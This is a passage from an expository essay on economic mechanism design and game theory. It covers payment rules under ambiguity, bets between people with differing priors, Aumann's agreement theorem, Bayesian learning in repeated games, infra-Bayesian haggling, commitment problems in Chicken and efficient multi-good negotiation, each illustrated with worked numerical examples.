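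Payments that are secret in this sense can also return leftover money to the bidders. *Exact Budget Balance via Payment-Rule Ambiguity* (Odahara, 2026) gives an example auction with bids of 9, 6 and 1, in which the winner would normally pay the auctioneer 6. The auctioneer announces two payment rules in advance and, after the bidding, picks one without looking at the bids. Under one rule, the winner pays 6 and the other two bidders receive 3 each. Under the other, nobody pays anything. Each bidder's worst case is the same as their normal payment, so a maxmin bidder has the same incentives as in the ordinary auction, and no money leaves the group.

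The same method can remove the surplus from the version of the road payments that never runs a deficit. When the residents' values were 60 and 45, they paid 55 and 50, which left a surplus of 5. The coordinator could instead announce that they will pay either 55 and 45 or 50 and 50. The method can return a surplus but cannot cover a deficit, so the efficient sale still needs an outside subsidy.

Odahara found that the method fails if all players know the exact probability of each rule, unless the original payments already balanced. Uncertainty about the frequency of even one rule can be enough for the method to work, but the payments have to grow as that uncertainty shrinks. Ties also reappear. In the auction, the bidder with value 6 could bid 8.90 and still lose, which would leave their worst case at zero and raise their rebate under the first rule from 3 to 4.45.

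## Two people who bet because their priors differ

Unlike maxmin traders, who doubt their own odds, some people are sure of their odds but disagree with each other. Suppose Ruth gives rain tomorrow a 70% chance and Dan gives it 30%, although both have seen the same forecasts. They bet one dollar at even odds, with Ruth betting on rain. Ruth expects to gain 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.40 dollars, and Dan expects the same gain. But the bet only moves a dollar from one of them to the other, whatever the weather.

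### Efficient by whose odds?

Like the earlier bet on a football match, this one is an improvement ex ante if each friend judges by their own odds, but not ex post. Ruth and Dan would both like a two-dollar bet even more. If they don't mind risk and have 100 dollars each, they will raise the stake until each has bet it all.

The simplest argument for the bet is that both friends want it and it affects nobody else. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, present a deeper argument before rejecting it. They compare two examples. In the first, one person values an apple as much as two bananas, the other values a banana as much as two apples, and they swap. In the second, two people bet on the price of oil because one thinks the probability of a high price is 2/3 and the other thinks it is 1/3. The two examples are mathematically the same. On one reading of Leonard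 Savage's theory of choice, a person's probabilities have no meaning beyond the choices they represent, so anyone who approves of the fruit swap should also approve of the bet.

Gilboa and colleagues call this view logically coherent but reply that tastes can't be wrong, whereas the chance of a high oil price can't be both 2/3 and 1/3. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) makes a similar objection with the example of a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a fast-growing neighbour. Some people in the poor country want the bridge because they expect it to end the old way of life, which they dislike. The rest want it because they expect it to leave that way of life intact. Mongin calls this agreement for contradictory reasons *spurious unanimity*. He argues that only people's reasons can give an observer a reason to act, and that contradictory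 reasons don't provide one. This doesn't mean the observer should oppose the bridge. A memorial article, *Philippe Mongin*, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident.

Respecting every shared preference also conflicts with having one's own prior. Ruth and Dan both want their bet, but an observer who counts their dollars equally values it at zero, whatever chance the observer gives to rain. Mongin proved that an observer who maximises an expected payoff and respects all strict unanimous preferences must, in general, adopt either the probabilities or the payoffs of one member of the group.

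### Two stricter tests

Gilboa and colleagues would count a change as an improvement only if it meets two conditions. Everyone it affects must prefer it by their own odds, and there must be a single set of odds at which they would all prefer it. The rain bet fails the second condition. If the chance of rain is *p*, Ruth gains 2*p* − 1 on average and Dan gains 1 − 2*p*, and these can't both be positive. The same reasoning excludes every pure bet. When people agree on the odds, those who start with certain wealth and don't enjoy risk will bet only if their average winnings are positive, and because everyone's winnings sum to zero, the averages can't all be positive.

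Trades that share risk can pass the test. In another of their examples, a computer scientist has an idea for a company that will earn 10 million dollars if it succeeds and lose the initial 1 million if it fails. She gives success a 90% chance but won't risk her own money. An investor who gives it only a 30% chance puts up the million in return for half the profit, and expects to gain 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.8 million. Both would also accept the deal at her odds, so its appeal doesn't depend on their disagreement.

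This test only stops counting the bet as an improvement. It never ranks not betting above betting, because Ruth and Dan both prefer the bet by their own odds. Gilboa and Samuelson argue in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the test may also exclude too much when players are not Bayesian. Suppose two maxmin players think the chance of rain is between 30% and 70%. One has a ticket that pays 10 dollars if it rains, and the other has a ticket that pays 10 dollars if it doesn't. Each ticket is worth 3 dollars to its owner, its expected payoff in the worst case. If they agree to split the winnings, each gets 5 dollars for certain. But this harmless trade fails the test too, because splitting can't raise both players' expected winnings at any single chance of rain.

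*A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) starts with a bet between two economists, Joseph Stiglitz and Robert Wilson, about whether a pillow contained natural down. Stiglitz thought the probability was 90%, and Wilson thought it was 10%. They had to cut the pillow open to find out. The loser would pay the winner 100 dollars, and the winner would spend 50 dollars replacing the pillow. Each expected to gain 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = 35 dollars. But if the same probability is used for both, whatever it is, their combined expected loss is 50 dollars.

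Under this criterion, an outcome is inefficient if, whichever mixture of their beliefs the players all held, some other outcome would be better for one player and worse for none. At Stiglitz's odds, for example, both men would do better if Wilson gave Stiglitz 80 dollars and they left the pillow alone.

A money bet between people who don't mind risk leaves their total payoff unchanged, so it isn't inefficient under the criterion. A bet between risk-averse people can be. Suppose Ruth and Dan each have 100 dollars and a payoff equal to the logarithm of their wealth. They then choose to bet 40 dollars at even odds, and each considers the bet as good as a gift of 8.58 dollars. If the chance of rain is in fact 50%, the bet is as bad for each as losing 8.35 dollars. Whatever probability of rain we use to evaluate both their payoffs, some certain division of their 200 dollars would be better for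 both than the bet.

The criterion can't rank some bets. Suppose Wilson had thought it 90% likely that the pillow was poisonous, and suppose discovering the poison would be worth 100 dollars to the public. The bet would then lose 35 dollars on average under Stiglitz's beliefs and gain 85 dollars under Wilson's.

Brunnermeier and colleagues admit that their criterion is paternalistic, because it ignores what people want given their own beliefs. They limit it to cases where the planner knows that some beliefs are distorted, for example by overconfidence, but not whose. They also set aside honest differences in priors, citing Morris's 1995 argument that rational people may have different priors, just as they have different attitudes to risk. If Ruth and Dan have made no mistake in reasoning, the criterion's premise doesn't hold for them, and the case against their 40-dollar bet is much weaker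 than the case against cutting open the pillow. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) studies which belief a planner should choose when everyone's may be distorted.

### A disagreement that pays for an efficient sale

Differing priors can also remove the obstacle to efficient trade. Return to the sale in which the seller's cost *c* and the buyer's value *v* are uniform between 0 and 1. Suppose the object changes hands whenever *v* is above *c*, and whether or not it does, the buyer pays the seller

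1/4 + (*v*² − *c*²)/2.

Honesty is an equilibrium and the budget balances. As with the earlier entry fees, an honest buyer expects a payoff of *v*²/2 − 1/12, so buyers with low values and sellers with high costs refuse to take part.

Now let the buyer be Ruth and the seller Dan, who agree about the distribution of costs and values but not about rain. If the contract includes an even-odds bet of 5/24 (about 0.21) on rain, each expects to gain 0.4 × 5/24 = 1/12 from it. That covers the largest expected loss from the sale, so every type takes part and every worthwhile sale happens without a subsidy. By the impossibility proof, the traders' expected gains must total 1/3. The sale provides 1/6, and the bet provides the other 1/6 because both expect to win it.

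A much smaller disagreement would be enough if the stakes could be larger. If Ruth gave rain 50.1% and Dan 49.9%, they would need to bet about 42 times the highest possible value of the object. They must also be unable to bet outside the sale, because otherwise a buyer with a low value would do so and refuse the contract. Participation is voluntary only in the sense that each trader expects not to lose by their own odds. At any shared odds, a buyer with value 0 and a seller with cost 1 expect to lose 1/6 between them. The outcome is ex post efficient, but some traders accept the contract only because they expect a gain, and at least one of them is wrong to expect it.

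### What a common prior does to disagreement

Talking could bring Ruth and Dan to agree in a case like the one in Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). There, two people think every possible bias of a coin equally likely, and each privately sees one toss. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

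Aumann's theorem says that if two people have the same prior, and the probabilities they now give to an event are *common knowledge*, then those probabilities are equal. Something is common knowledge when both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

We can divide the smallest set of possibilities that is common knowledge according to what Ruth might have learned. Her probability for the event is the same number *q* in every part, since otherwise it would not be common knowledge. Averaging over the parts shows that her prior probability of the event within the whole set is also *q*. The same argument for Dan gives his number, *r*. Both numbers are the probability of the event within the same set, *q* under Ruth's prior and *r* under Dan's, so they must be equal if the two share a prior but can differ otherwise.

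Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, showed how two people can reach common knowledge of their probabilities by taking turns stating them, each revising after hearing the other. If they share a common prior and there are finitely many possible pieces of information, they always end up agreeing.

This example of the procedure is Aumann's, with cards in place of his abstract states. Someone draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and asks Ruth and Dan for the chance that it is 1 or 4. Ruth learns only whether the card is in the lower or upper pair. Dan learns only whether it is card 4. The card is 1. In the third column of the table, both initially think all four cards are equally likely. In the last column, Dan instead gives card 1 a 10% chance and each of the others 30%, and both know that their priors differ.

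| Speaker | What the answer reveals | Answer with a common prior | Answer when Dan's prior differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Nothing, since she would give it for either pair | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Dan | The card is not 4 | 1/3 | 1/7 |
| Ruth | The card is not 3, or she would now answer 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Dan | Nothing more | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Ruth's second answer is the same as her first, but it gives new information because Dan has spoken in between. In both versions of the story, they end up knowing that the card is 1 or 2. They then agree if they have a common prior. If their priors differ, they still disagree, even though they have shared everything useful and trust each other completely. The friends who differ about rain are in this position from the start, since they had the same information before they spoke.

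People can agree without having pooled what they know. Suppose Ruth and Dan each see one of two fair coins and estimate the chance that the coins match. Both say 1/2, so neither learns anything, though together they could answer with certainty. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that such cases are rare and that a small change usually removes them. Mongin used a similar example to argue against the idea that an observer should accept any probability judgement that everyone shares. Two people each draw a ball, with replacement, from an urn in which, say, 10% of the balls are white. Both draw white, and each privately tells the observer that there is only a 10% chance that the number of white draws is even. The observer can infer that both drew white, so the number is certainly even. The two would have reached the same conclusion if they had spoken to each other first.

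An observer can't tell from a conversation whether priors differ. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) proves that any finite exchange of probabilities could be the opening of a rational conversation between people with a common prior, provided that whenever one claims certainty, the other agrees at once. Ruth and Dan could keep repeating "70%" and "30%" and still have a common prior and be exchanging information. This is a problem for a planner who wants to forbid bets that rest on mistakes.

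Aumann reports that John Harsanyi argued for a common prior on the grounds that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann thought his own theorem might count as evidence against this view, because people who respect each other's opinions often go on disagreeing. But he considered the evidence inconclusive, since such people may suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning.

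*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) cites Scott Aaronson's result that two honest parties with a common prior need at most on the order of 1/(*δε*²) messages to agree within *ε* with probability 1 − *δ*, however many states of the world there are. Without a common prior, Nayebi's bound is on the order of *D* + 1/(*ε*²*δ*²) messages, where *D* is the number of states. In the proof, the parties find a common prior along the way, which Ruth and Dan did not do by talking honestly.

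### When the other side may know more

If two people share a prior, agreeing to a bet gives each of them a reason to back out. If it were common knowledge that both expected to gain, the averaging in Aumann's proof would make both average gains positive under the same probabilities. That is impossible because the gains sum to zero. Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey drew this conclusion for financial markets in 1982.

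People with different priors may both want to bet, but the possibility that one has private information can make the other refuse. Suppose Ruth gives rain a 70% chance and considers a one-dollar bet on it at even odds with Dan. She thinks there is an even chance that he has seen a radar image that settles whether it will rain. If he hasn't, she expects to gain $0.40. If he has, he will bet only when it is going to stay dry, so she expects to lose $0.30. Overall she expects to gain $0.05, so she accepts. If she gave rain only a 60% chance, she would expect to lose $0.10 and would refuse, even if Dan's own estimate without the image were far lower. In this example she accepts only if she gives rain more than a 2/3 chance.

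In *Trade with Heterogeneous Prior Beliefs and Asymmetric Information*, Morris (1994) found general conditions on people's beliefs under which new information leads to no trade in several trading environments. He derived them by relating the priors to ordinary and incentive-compatible versions of ex ante, interim and ex post efficiency.

Gizatulina and Hellman (2019), in *No trade and yes trade theorems for heterogeneous priors*, go further and argue that speculative trade is impossible even with different priors if the players' rationality is common knowledge. Trade becomes acceptable once one side thinks there is even a slight chance that the other is irrational. On this account, Ruth and Dan would bet only if they disagreed about the weather and at least one of them had some doubt that the other was rational.

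### When the priors themselves are secret

If Ruth and Dan don't know each other's odds, each has a reason to seem less keen on the bet to get better terms, as a buyer does with an object. Eliaz and Spiegler (2007), in *A Mechanism-Design Approach to Speculative Trade*, asked whether a mechanism can still realise all the gains from betting, judged by each player's own odds. In their model, the event can't settle the bet because only one player sees it.

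Suppose Ruth runs a café. She will find out whether the season is busy, but Dan will see only whether she hires a second waiter. In a busy season, hiring earns her 10 more than not hiring, and in a quiet season it earns her 10 less. They can bet on whether she hires, but if the bet paid her over 10 more for hiring than for not hiring, she would hire even in a quiet season. The largest safe bet on a busy season is therefore one in which Dan pays Ruth 5 if she hires and Ruth pays Dan 5 if she doesn't. If Ruth thinks a busy season is 70% likely and Dan thinks it is 30% likely, each expects to gain 2 from this bet.

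When Ruth and Dan keep their probabilities of a busy season secret, they can hold an auction. Each submits a sealed bid, and the higher bidder pays the other half of the winning bid for the right to receive 10 from them if Ruth hires. If each person's probability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the equilibrium bid is 13.33 times that probability. Ruth bids 9.33 and Dan bids 4, so Ruth wins and pays Dan 4.67. She expects to gain 7 − 4.67 = 2.33, and he expects to gain 4.67 − 3 = 1.67. Their total expected gain of 4 is the most they could get if they knew each other's probabilities, and Ruth still hires exactly when she should.

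Eliaz and Spiegler proved that this problem is equivalent to dividing a jointly owned object. Here the object is a claim that pays 20 in a busy season and nothing otherwise, so each player values it at 20 times the probability they give to a busy season. Ruth in effect owns half of the claim even without a bet, because hiring in a busy season earns her 10. The two players are therefore half-owners, and their incentives to lie offset each other, as in the earlier example.

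The shares depend on what it would cost Ruth to hire, or not to hire, against her own interest. When the two costs are equal, the auction realises all the gains for every distribution of the players' odds. The more the costs differ, the fewer distributions allow this. If an idle waiter cost Ruth nothing, Dan would never agree to pay her for hiring one. Ruth could then only sell her claim and Dan could only buy it, so the impossibility theorem for a seller and a buyer would apply to every distribution. *Bargaining Over Bets* (2008) reaches a similar conclusion for players who bet on the outcome of a game they both play.

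The rules of the auction don't depend on the distribution of the players' odds, but the players need to know it to choose their bids. In Eliaz and Spiegler's model, that distribution is common knowledge, so Ruth and Dan may disagree about the season but must agree about how likely each possible disagreement was.

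## A repeated game whose players' priors leave out the truth

Ruth and Dan, like most of the other players, met only once. People who deal with each other repeatedly have something to lose by cheating today, which can make an efficient outcome possible without a subsidy or a binding contract.

Suppose the same two traders meet every week for a sale in which the cost *c* and the value *v* are drawn afresh, each uniform between 0 and 1. They use the earlier contract, in which the buyer pays the seller 1/4 + (*v*² − *c*²)/2 whether or not the object changes hands. A buyer with a low value would refuse it in a one-off sale, but each trader gains 1/12 a week on average. If each week matters 0.9 times as much as the one before, all later weeks together are worth 9 × 1/12 = 3/4 today. Neither trader can save more than 3/4 by backing out, because the buyer never owes more than that, and a seller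 who hands over the object gives up at most 1 and receives at least 1/4. So if the first refusal ends the relationship, nobody refuses, and every worthwhile sale takes place.

Miller (2005), in *The dynamic cost of ex post incentive compatibility in repeated games*, builds on a general result of this kind. Patient players who have a common prior and report simultaneously can achieve by themselves whatever an outside designer could achieve with compulsory participation. The weekly sale needs both the common prior and the simultaneous reports. If the buyer reported first, a seller with cost 0.2 who heard a report of 0.8 would gain by claiming a cost of 0.

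Miller then asked what patient players can achieve if honesty must be each player's best choice whatever the others' types are. In many games, they can't achieve full efficiency. As in the road project, efficient decisions then require payments whose total varies with the reports. Players can pay each other in promises of better treatment later, but the total promised can't exceed the value of the best possible future, so after some reports it must fall below that value. Greater patience makes each week's loss a smaller part of the whole but gives more weight to later losses, and the two effects cancel out. When two players repeatedly divide things between them, their best arrangement under this requirement sometimes gives an object to the one who values it less.

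### Learning to predict the other player

These arrangements also require each player to know the other's strategy. Suppose instead that Ruth and Dan play the Prisoner's Dilemma every week, and each knows only their own payoffs. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. With the same weight of 0.9 on each following week, one equilibrium is for both to cooperate until somebody defects and then defect forever. In another, both defect every week.

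In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) studied repeated games whose players don't initially know each other's strategies. Each player has a prior over the other's strategies and chooses a best response to it. A prior contains a *grain of truth* if it gives positive probability to the strategy the other player actually uses. They showed that if both players' priors contain a grain of truth, the players eventually predict play accurately, and their play comes to resemble an equilibrium.

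Ruth can learn to predict Dan's moves even if her prior gives his true strategy only a small probability. Suppose his strategy involves no chance and she gives it a probability of 1/1000. Her prior then gives the sequence of moves he actually makes a probability of at least 1/1000. Each time she thinks his actual next move is no more than 50% likely, the probability of the sequence so far at least halves, so this can happen at most nine times.

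Accurate prediction doesn't make the outcome efficient, though. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) discusses an example of Kalai and Lehrer's that uses a list of strategies. Each strategy cooperates until a certain week, or indefinitely, and defects forever from that week or after any defection. Whatever probabilities Ruth gives to the strategies on the list, one of them is a best response. Suppose Ruth and Dan each think it 90% likely that the other will stop cooperating in week 5, and give most of the remaining probability to never stopping and a little to every other week. Each does best to defect in week 4. From then on both defect, both predict it correctly, and each gets 1 a week instead of 2.

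### Why two similar players may both fail

No prior contains a grain of truth for every strategy Dan might play. However Ruth predicts his moves, some strategy always makes the move she considers less likely. The problem is worse if Ruth also chooses her best response. Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, proved that in many repeated games, players with sufficiently diverse beliefs each choose a strategy that the other was certain would not be played.

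Matching Pennies shows why. Ruth and Dan each show heads or tails. Ruth wins 1 from Dan if the coins match, and Dan wins 1 from Ruth if they differ. Suppose Ruth's strategy involves no chance, and Dan's strategy is to show the opposite of what hers prescribes, so that he wins every round. If Ruth could learn to predict this, after enough losses she would expect to lose the next round too and would do better to switch. So her strategy can be a best response only if she has ruled Dan's out. But Dan's strategy is as simple as hers, since it follows the same steps and then reverses the result. Tossing coins doesn't help her, because a strategy that uses chance is a best response only if every chance-free strategy it could produce is one too.

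In an example from Nachbar's working paper, each player thinks the other will show heads every time, show tails every time, or toss a fair coin every time. Each player's best response is to watch the first round and then exploit what it revealed, a strategy neither expects from the other. Suppose both show heads in the first round. Ruth, who wins when the coins match, then shows heads in every later round, while Dan, who wins when they differ, shows tails. Once Ruth has seen heads and then tails, she concludes that Dan is tossing a fair coin. She loses every round after the first but sees no reason to change, because all strategies do equally well against a fair coin.

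Nachbar's theorem does not cover the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting is the better move in any single round, so it doesn't contradict the example with the list of stopping weeks. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that the theorem's learning requirement is also too strong, because players only need to be able to learn the strategies that are optimal for the other side. With this weaker requirement, players can learn an equilibrium in an important class of games that includes coordination games.

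Wyeth and colleagues found a very large set of strategies that avoids the problem. It contains every strategy that a computer program could carry out and the best responses to every reasonable prior over the set. The programs may consult a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs are likely to do, including programs that consult it. Suppose a program uses the oracle to check whether it is itself more likely to show heads than tails, then shows tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. The oracle answers yes or no at random with equal chances, so the program shows heads half the time and the answer is consistent. Nachbar's theorem does not apply because it assumes that any strategy using chance has a related strategy in the set that does not, and some strategies that consult the oracle have none.

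Ordinary computers can approximate a suitable oracle ever more closely, but we can never tell how close the approximation is. All players also have to use the same oracle, and there are an enormous number of possible ones. Even then, in a known repeated game, the players converge only to approximate equilibrium play, which can mean defecting forever.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles to study AI agents that predict their own actions and those of other agents. Such an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose. It cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself because it expects the copy to do the same. This can lead to efficient outcomes that ordinary equilibria rule out, but only between players who believe they are alike.

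### Acting on the most favourable hypothesis left

Another approach doesn't require a prior to describe the other player completely. In *infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, a hypothesis may leave parts of the world unspecified, and players judge their options by the worst case over those parts, as maxmin traders do with a set of priors. According to an interview with Kosoy on the podcast AXRP (2021), the framework is meant for situations where the truth may lie outside all the hypotheses a player can consider. *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, an essay that a collaborator wrote from Kosoy's draft, applies this idea to repeated games.

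Ruth starts with a finite list of hypotheses about Dan and a prior over them. Each hypothesis specifies which moves Dan might make in each situation, but not how he chooses among them. Its value is the average payoff that Ruth can be sure of if the hypothesis is true and she plays as well as possible. "Dan always cooperates" has a value of 3, because Ruth can defect every week. "Dan can do anything" has a value of 1, because by defecting she always gets at least that much. Ruth then follows these steps:

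1. She discards every hypothesis that Dan's moves have contradicted.
2. Among the rest, she finds those with the highest value.
3. She picks one of these at random, with odds given by her prior.
4. She plays whatever is best if it is true, until Dan's moves contradict it, and then returns to step 1.

She never runs out of hypotheses, because "Dan can do anything" is always on her list. Dan does the same with his own list and prior, which need not resemble hers. *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* has an older rule in which players also replace a hypothesis when it fails a test. In haggling, unlike that rule, players always try the most favourable hypotheses first.

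In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Ruth and Dan both start by assuming that the other always cooperates. Both defect, so both hypotheses fail immediately. Next they might try "the other cooperates as long as I cooperate every tenth week", which has a value of 2.9. That fails too, since they can't both exploit each other most of the time. The payoffs they demand keep falling until both demands can be met together. If Ruth gets *x* ≤ 2, Dan can get at most 3 − *x*/2, so demands of 2 and 2 are compatible, as are 1.6 and 2.2.

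Compatible demands are not enough, because both players must start cooperating at the same time. *Password hypotheses* make this possible. Such a hypothesis allows Dan to do anything while Ruth plays a particular sequence of moves, the password, and from then on has him cooperate as long as she does. Dan doesn't know Ruth's password and doesn't need to. In this example, all the hypotheses have a value close to 2:

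| Week | Ruth | Dan | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects (password, 1 of 3) | Defects (password, 1 of 2) | |
| 2 | Cooperates (2 of 3) | Defects (2 of 2) | |
| 3 | Defects (3 of 3) | Cooperates, expecting the same | Dan's hypothesis fails |
| 4 | Cooperates, expecting the same | Defects (new password, 1 of 3) | Ruth's hypothesis fails |
| 5 | Defects (new password, 1 of 2) | Cooperates (2 of 3) | |
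| 6 | Cooperates (2 of 2) | Defects (3 of 3) | |
| 7 onwards | Cooperates | Cooperates | Neither hypothesis ever fails |

They cooperate because their passwords happened to end in the same week. Neither had to know anything about the other's payoffs, prior or strategy. If they have many passwords of different lengths to try, their passwords are likely to end together eventually. For unequal demands such as 1.6 and 2.2, they must also agree on the weeks in which Dan may defect.

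The result depends on how many ambitious hypotheses each player has. If the two lists are similar, Ruth and Dan probably end up cooperating nearly all the time. If Ruth's list has slightly fewer ambitious hypotheses, her demands fall faster, and Dan defects on her in some weeks. If it has far fewer, she soon demands only 1. Dan might then get as much as 2.5, but more likely, she settles on the hypothesis "Dan can do anything" and defects forever. Dan's best response is then to defect too, and each gets 1.

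### What is proved and what is conjectured

The essay proves that each player gets at least the value of any true hypothesis on their list, in the limit as players become perfectly patient. The true hypothesis only needs to have some positive probability in the prior. While it remains on the list, Ruth never acts on a hypothesis with a lower value. If she acts on a false hypothesis, either it keeps matching Dan's moves and she gets roughly its value, or it fails and she drops it for good. Her list is finite, so this kind of failure can happen only a limited number of times.

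If the payoffs differ by at most *R*, and Ruth has *H* hypotheses that each distinguish at most *N* situations, the proof in *Infra-Bayesian haggling* puts her average shortfall at no more than

(1 − *γ*) × 3*HN*²*R*,

where *γ* is the weight of each week relative to the one before. With 100 hypotheses, five situations and payoffs from 0 to 3, this is 22,500 × (1 − *γ*). At a weight of 0.9 the bound is meaningless. To bring it below 0.03, the weight must be about 0.999999.

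The theorem also establishes little about efficiency. The only hypothesis certain to be true is "Dan can do anything", which guarantees Ruth only the payoff of 1 that she gets when both defect. The essay's stronger statements are conjectures. One is that in games with one outcome that is best for everybody, players will find that outcome with a probability approaching 1 as their lists grow, if passwords keep a fixed share of the prior and vary enough in length. Another is that two-player games in general will end either in a nearly efficient outcome or with one player getting only the minimax payoff, the amount they can secure whatever the other does, while the other responds as well as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the second result is mutual defection, so efficiency would not be guaranteed even if this conjecture were true. Kosoy, reviewing the essay, called the argument "pretty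 informal" and said that there was not yet even a rigorous conjecture.

The conjecture fails with three players. In one of the essay's examples, Alice, Bob and Charlie can get payoffs of (3, 3, 1), (1, 1, 3) or (2, 2, 0), respectively. All three start by demanding 3. If their demands fall at the same rate, Alice and Bob reach 2 together and settle on (2, 2, 0), although (3, 3, 1) would be better for everyone.

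The argument has several restrictions even with two players. The hypotheses specify which moves are possible but not how likely they are, so Ruth's list can include "Dan defects 10% of the time at random" only as part of "Dan can do anything". Mistakes must be recoverable, which excludes the hypothesis that Dan will punish any defection forever. Against an opponent who really does that, Ruth gets 1 less each week after her opening defection. The argument also covers only rules that try the most favourable hypothesis first. Later work, announced in *Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory*, bounds a learner's losses in a much more general setting, but does not determine what outcome two hagglers reach.

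### Would a self-interested player haggle?

Suppose Dan knows that Ruth follows the rule. He can defect whenever she expects him to cooperate. Each defection loses him a few weeks but permanently removes one of her more ambitious hypotheses. If he is patient, he can keep doing this until she settles for 1.6 and he gets 2.2. The proved guarantee doesn't prevent this, because it compares Ruth's payoff with the hypotheses that are true of Dan's behaviour, and Dan's behaviour depends on how she learns. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, criticise the standard measure of learning in repeated games for a similar reason, and propose one that accounts for how opponents would have responded.

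Dan can also follow the rule to the letter and choose a stubborn list, with many hypotheses worth 2.2 or more and nothing between 2.2 and 1. If Ruth does the same, neither gives way until both fall back on "the other can do anything". Their average weekly payoffs, with Ruth's first, are then roughly:

| | Dan flexible | Dan stubborn |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruth flexible** | 2, 2 | 1.6, 2.2 |
| **Ruth stubborn** | 2.2, 1.6 | 1, 1 |

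Each player wants to be stubborn if the other is flexible, and flexible if the other is stubborn. So a self-interested player has no reason to choose a list that leads to an equal split, and if both players try to gain an advantage, they get the worst result in the table.

### A possibility that one player has not thought of

Games with this structure are called Chicken, after two drivers who speed towards each other until one swerves. A driver who is visibly committed to going straight wins, so both want to commit early, perhaps before they have thought of everything that matters. Macé, Clifton and Kollin studied this problem in *Open-minded updatelessness* because they worry that early advanced AI systems might make such commitments hastily.

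In one example, Alice plays against a predictor that foresees her plan and chooses its best response. Alice gets 0 if she goes straight and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor goes straight, and −10 if they crash. Her best plan is to go straight whatever happens, because the predictor will then swerve.

But the predictor might be "crazy" and go straight whatever she plans. If Alice assigns this probability *p*, going straight gives her an average payoff of −10*p*. Planning to swerve if the predictor goes straight gives her −1, because the normal and crazy predictors would both then go straight. So she should plan to swerve if *p* is above 1/10.

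Suppose that a crazy predictor has never occurred to Alice. She commits to going straight, sees the predictor go straight too, and only then thinks of the possibility. She can't use Bayes' rule, because she has no earlier probability to revise. Macé and colleagues compare two responses. A *closed-minded* Alice keeps to her plan and crashes if the predictor is crazy. An *open-minded* Alice asks what probability she should have given to a crazy predictor at the start, and switches to the plan that would have been best at the start given that probability. If she decides on one half, she gets −1 from swerving and −5 from going straight.

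The normal predictor can exploit this. It foresees that going straight will make Alice think of the crazy type and swerve, so it goes straight. Alice then gets −1, whereas the predictor would have swerved if she were closed-minded. Macé and colleagues show that in general no way of revising plans is both immune to this trick and optimal by the priors a player holds after thinking of the new possibility. They prefer optimality and accept that others will sometimes exploit it. Their preference seems right when crazy opponents are a real danger, but the choice depends on a probability that Alice has to invent after she thinks of the crazy type. A popular principle, reverse Bayesianism, keeps the ratios between her old probabilities the same but doesn't determine how much probability to give the new possibility.

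If predictors could prove their type, Alice could commit to swerving only against a predictor that had proved it was crazy, but she would have to think of that possibility before she committed.

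## A negotiation over several goods at once

In the weekly sale, a trader accepted a bad week because good weeks would follow. Two traders who meet only once can get a similar benefit by dealing in several goods at once. Suppose a seller has some rugs, each of which costs her either 0 or 8 to give up and is worth either 2 or 10 to the buyer. With one rug, and each cost and value equally likely, this is Myerson's sale with every figure divided by ten, and no protocol achieves more than 95% of the first best.

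Now suppose she has four rugs, and both traders know that each of the four possible pairings (0 with 2, 0 with 10, 8 with 2, and 8 with 10) occurs exactly once, in an unknown order. Three of the four sales are worthwhile, and together they create a gain of 2 + 10 + 2 = 14. The traders know this total before they negotiate, but neither knows which three rugs should be sold. Jackson, Sonnenschein and colleagues (2025) showed in *Negotiations with Multidimensional Uncertainty and the Efficiency of Integrated Deals* that traders in this position can get the whole gain if the rules let them make rich enough offers. The rug example and the proofs come from an earlier paper by three of them, *A Theory of Efficient Negotiations* (Jackson, Sonnenschein and Xing, 2016).

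### The same margin on any choice of rugs

Suppose rugs 1 and 2 cost the seller nothing and rugs 3 and 4 cost her 8 each. The best deal includes rugs 1 and 2 and whichever of the others the buyer values at 10. The seller doesn't have to find out which one that is, because she can offer him any selection at her cost plus 7. He would then pay 15 for either rugs 1, 2 and 3 or rugs 1, 2 and 4.

The buyer gains 22 − 15 = 7 if he picks the efficient three, and at most 5 from any other selection. The seller gains 7 whatever he picks, so his private information can't lower her gain. The buyer keeps everything above her margin, so he chooses the selection that creates the largest total gain. Jackson and colleagues call this kind of offer *share-demanding*.

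She might prefer a margin of 8, of course, or 13. In their model the two traders take turns to make offers, and each refusal costs them a period. Suppose a period is a week and a gain next week is worth 0.9 of the same gain today. Let *M* be the most that the seller can get in any equilibrium when it is her turn. If the buyer refuses her offer, he can offer her slightly more than 0.9*M* next week, which she will accept, and keep the rest of the 14. So he refuses anything today that gives him less than 0.9(14 − 0.9*M*), and therefore

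*M* ≤ 14 − 0.9(14 − 0.9*M*) = 1.4 + 0.81*M*,

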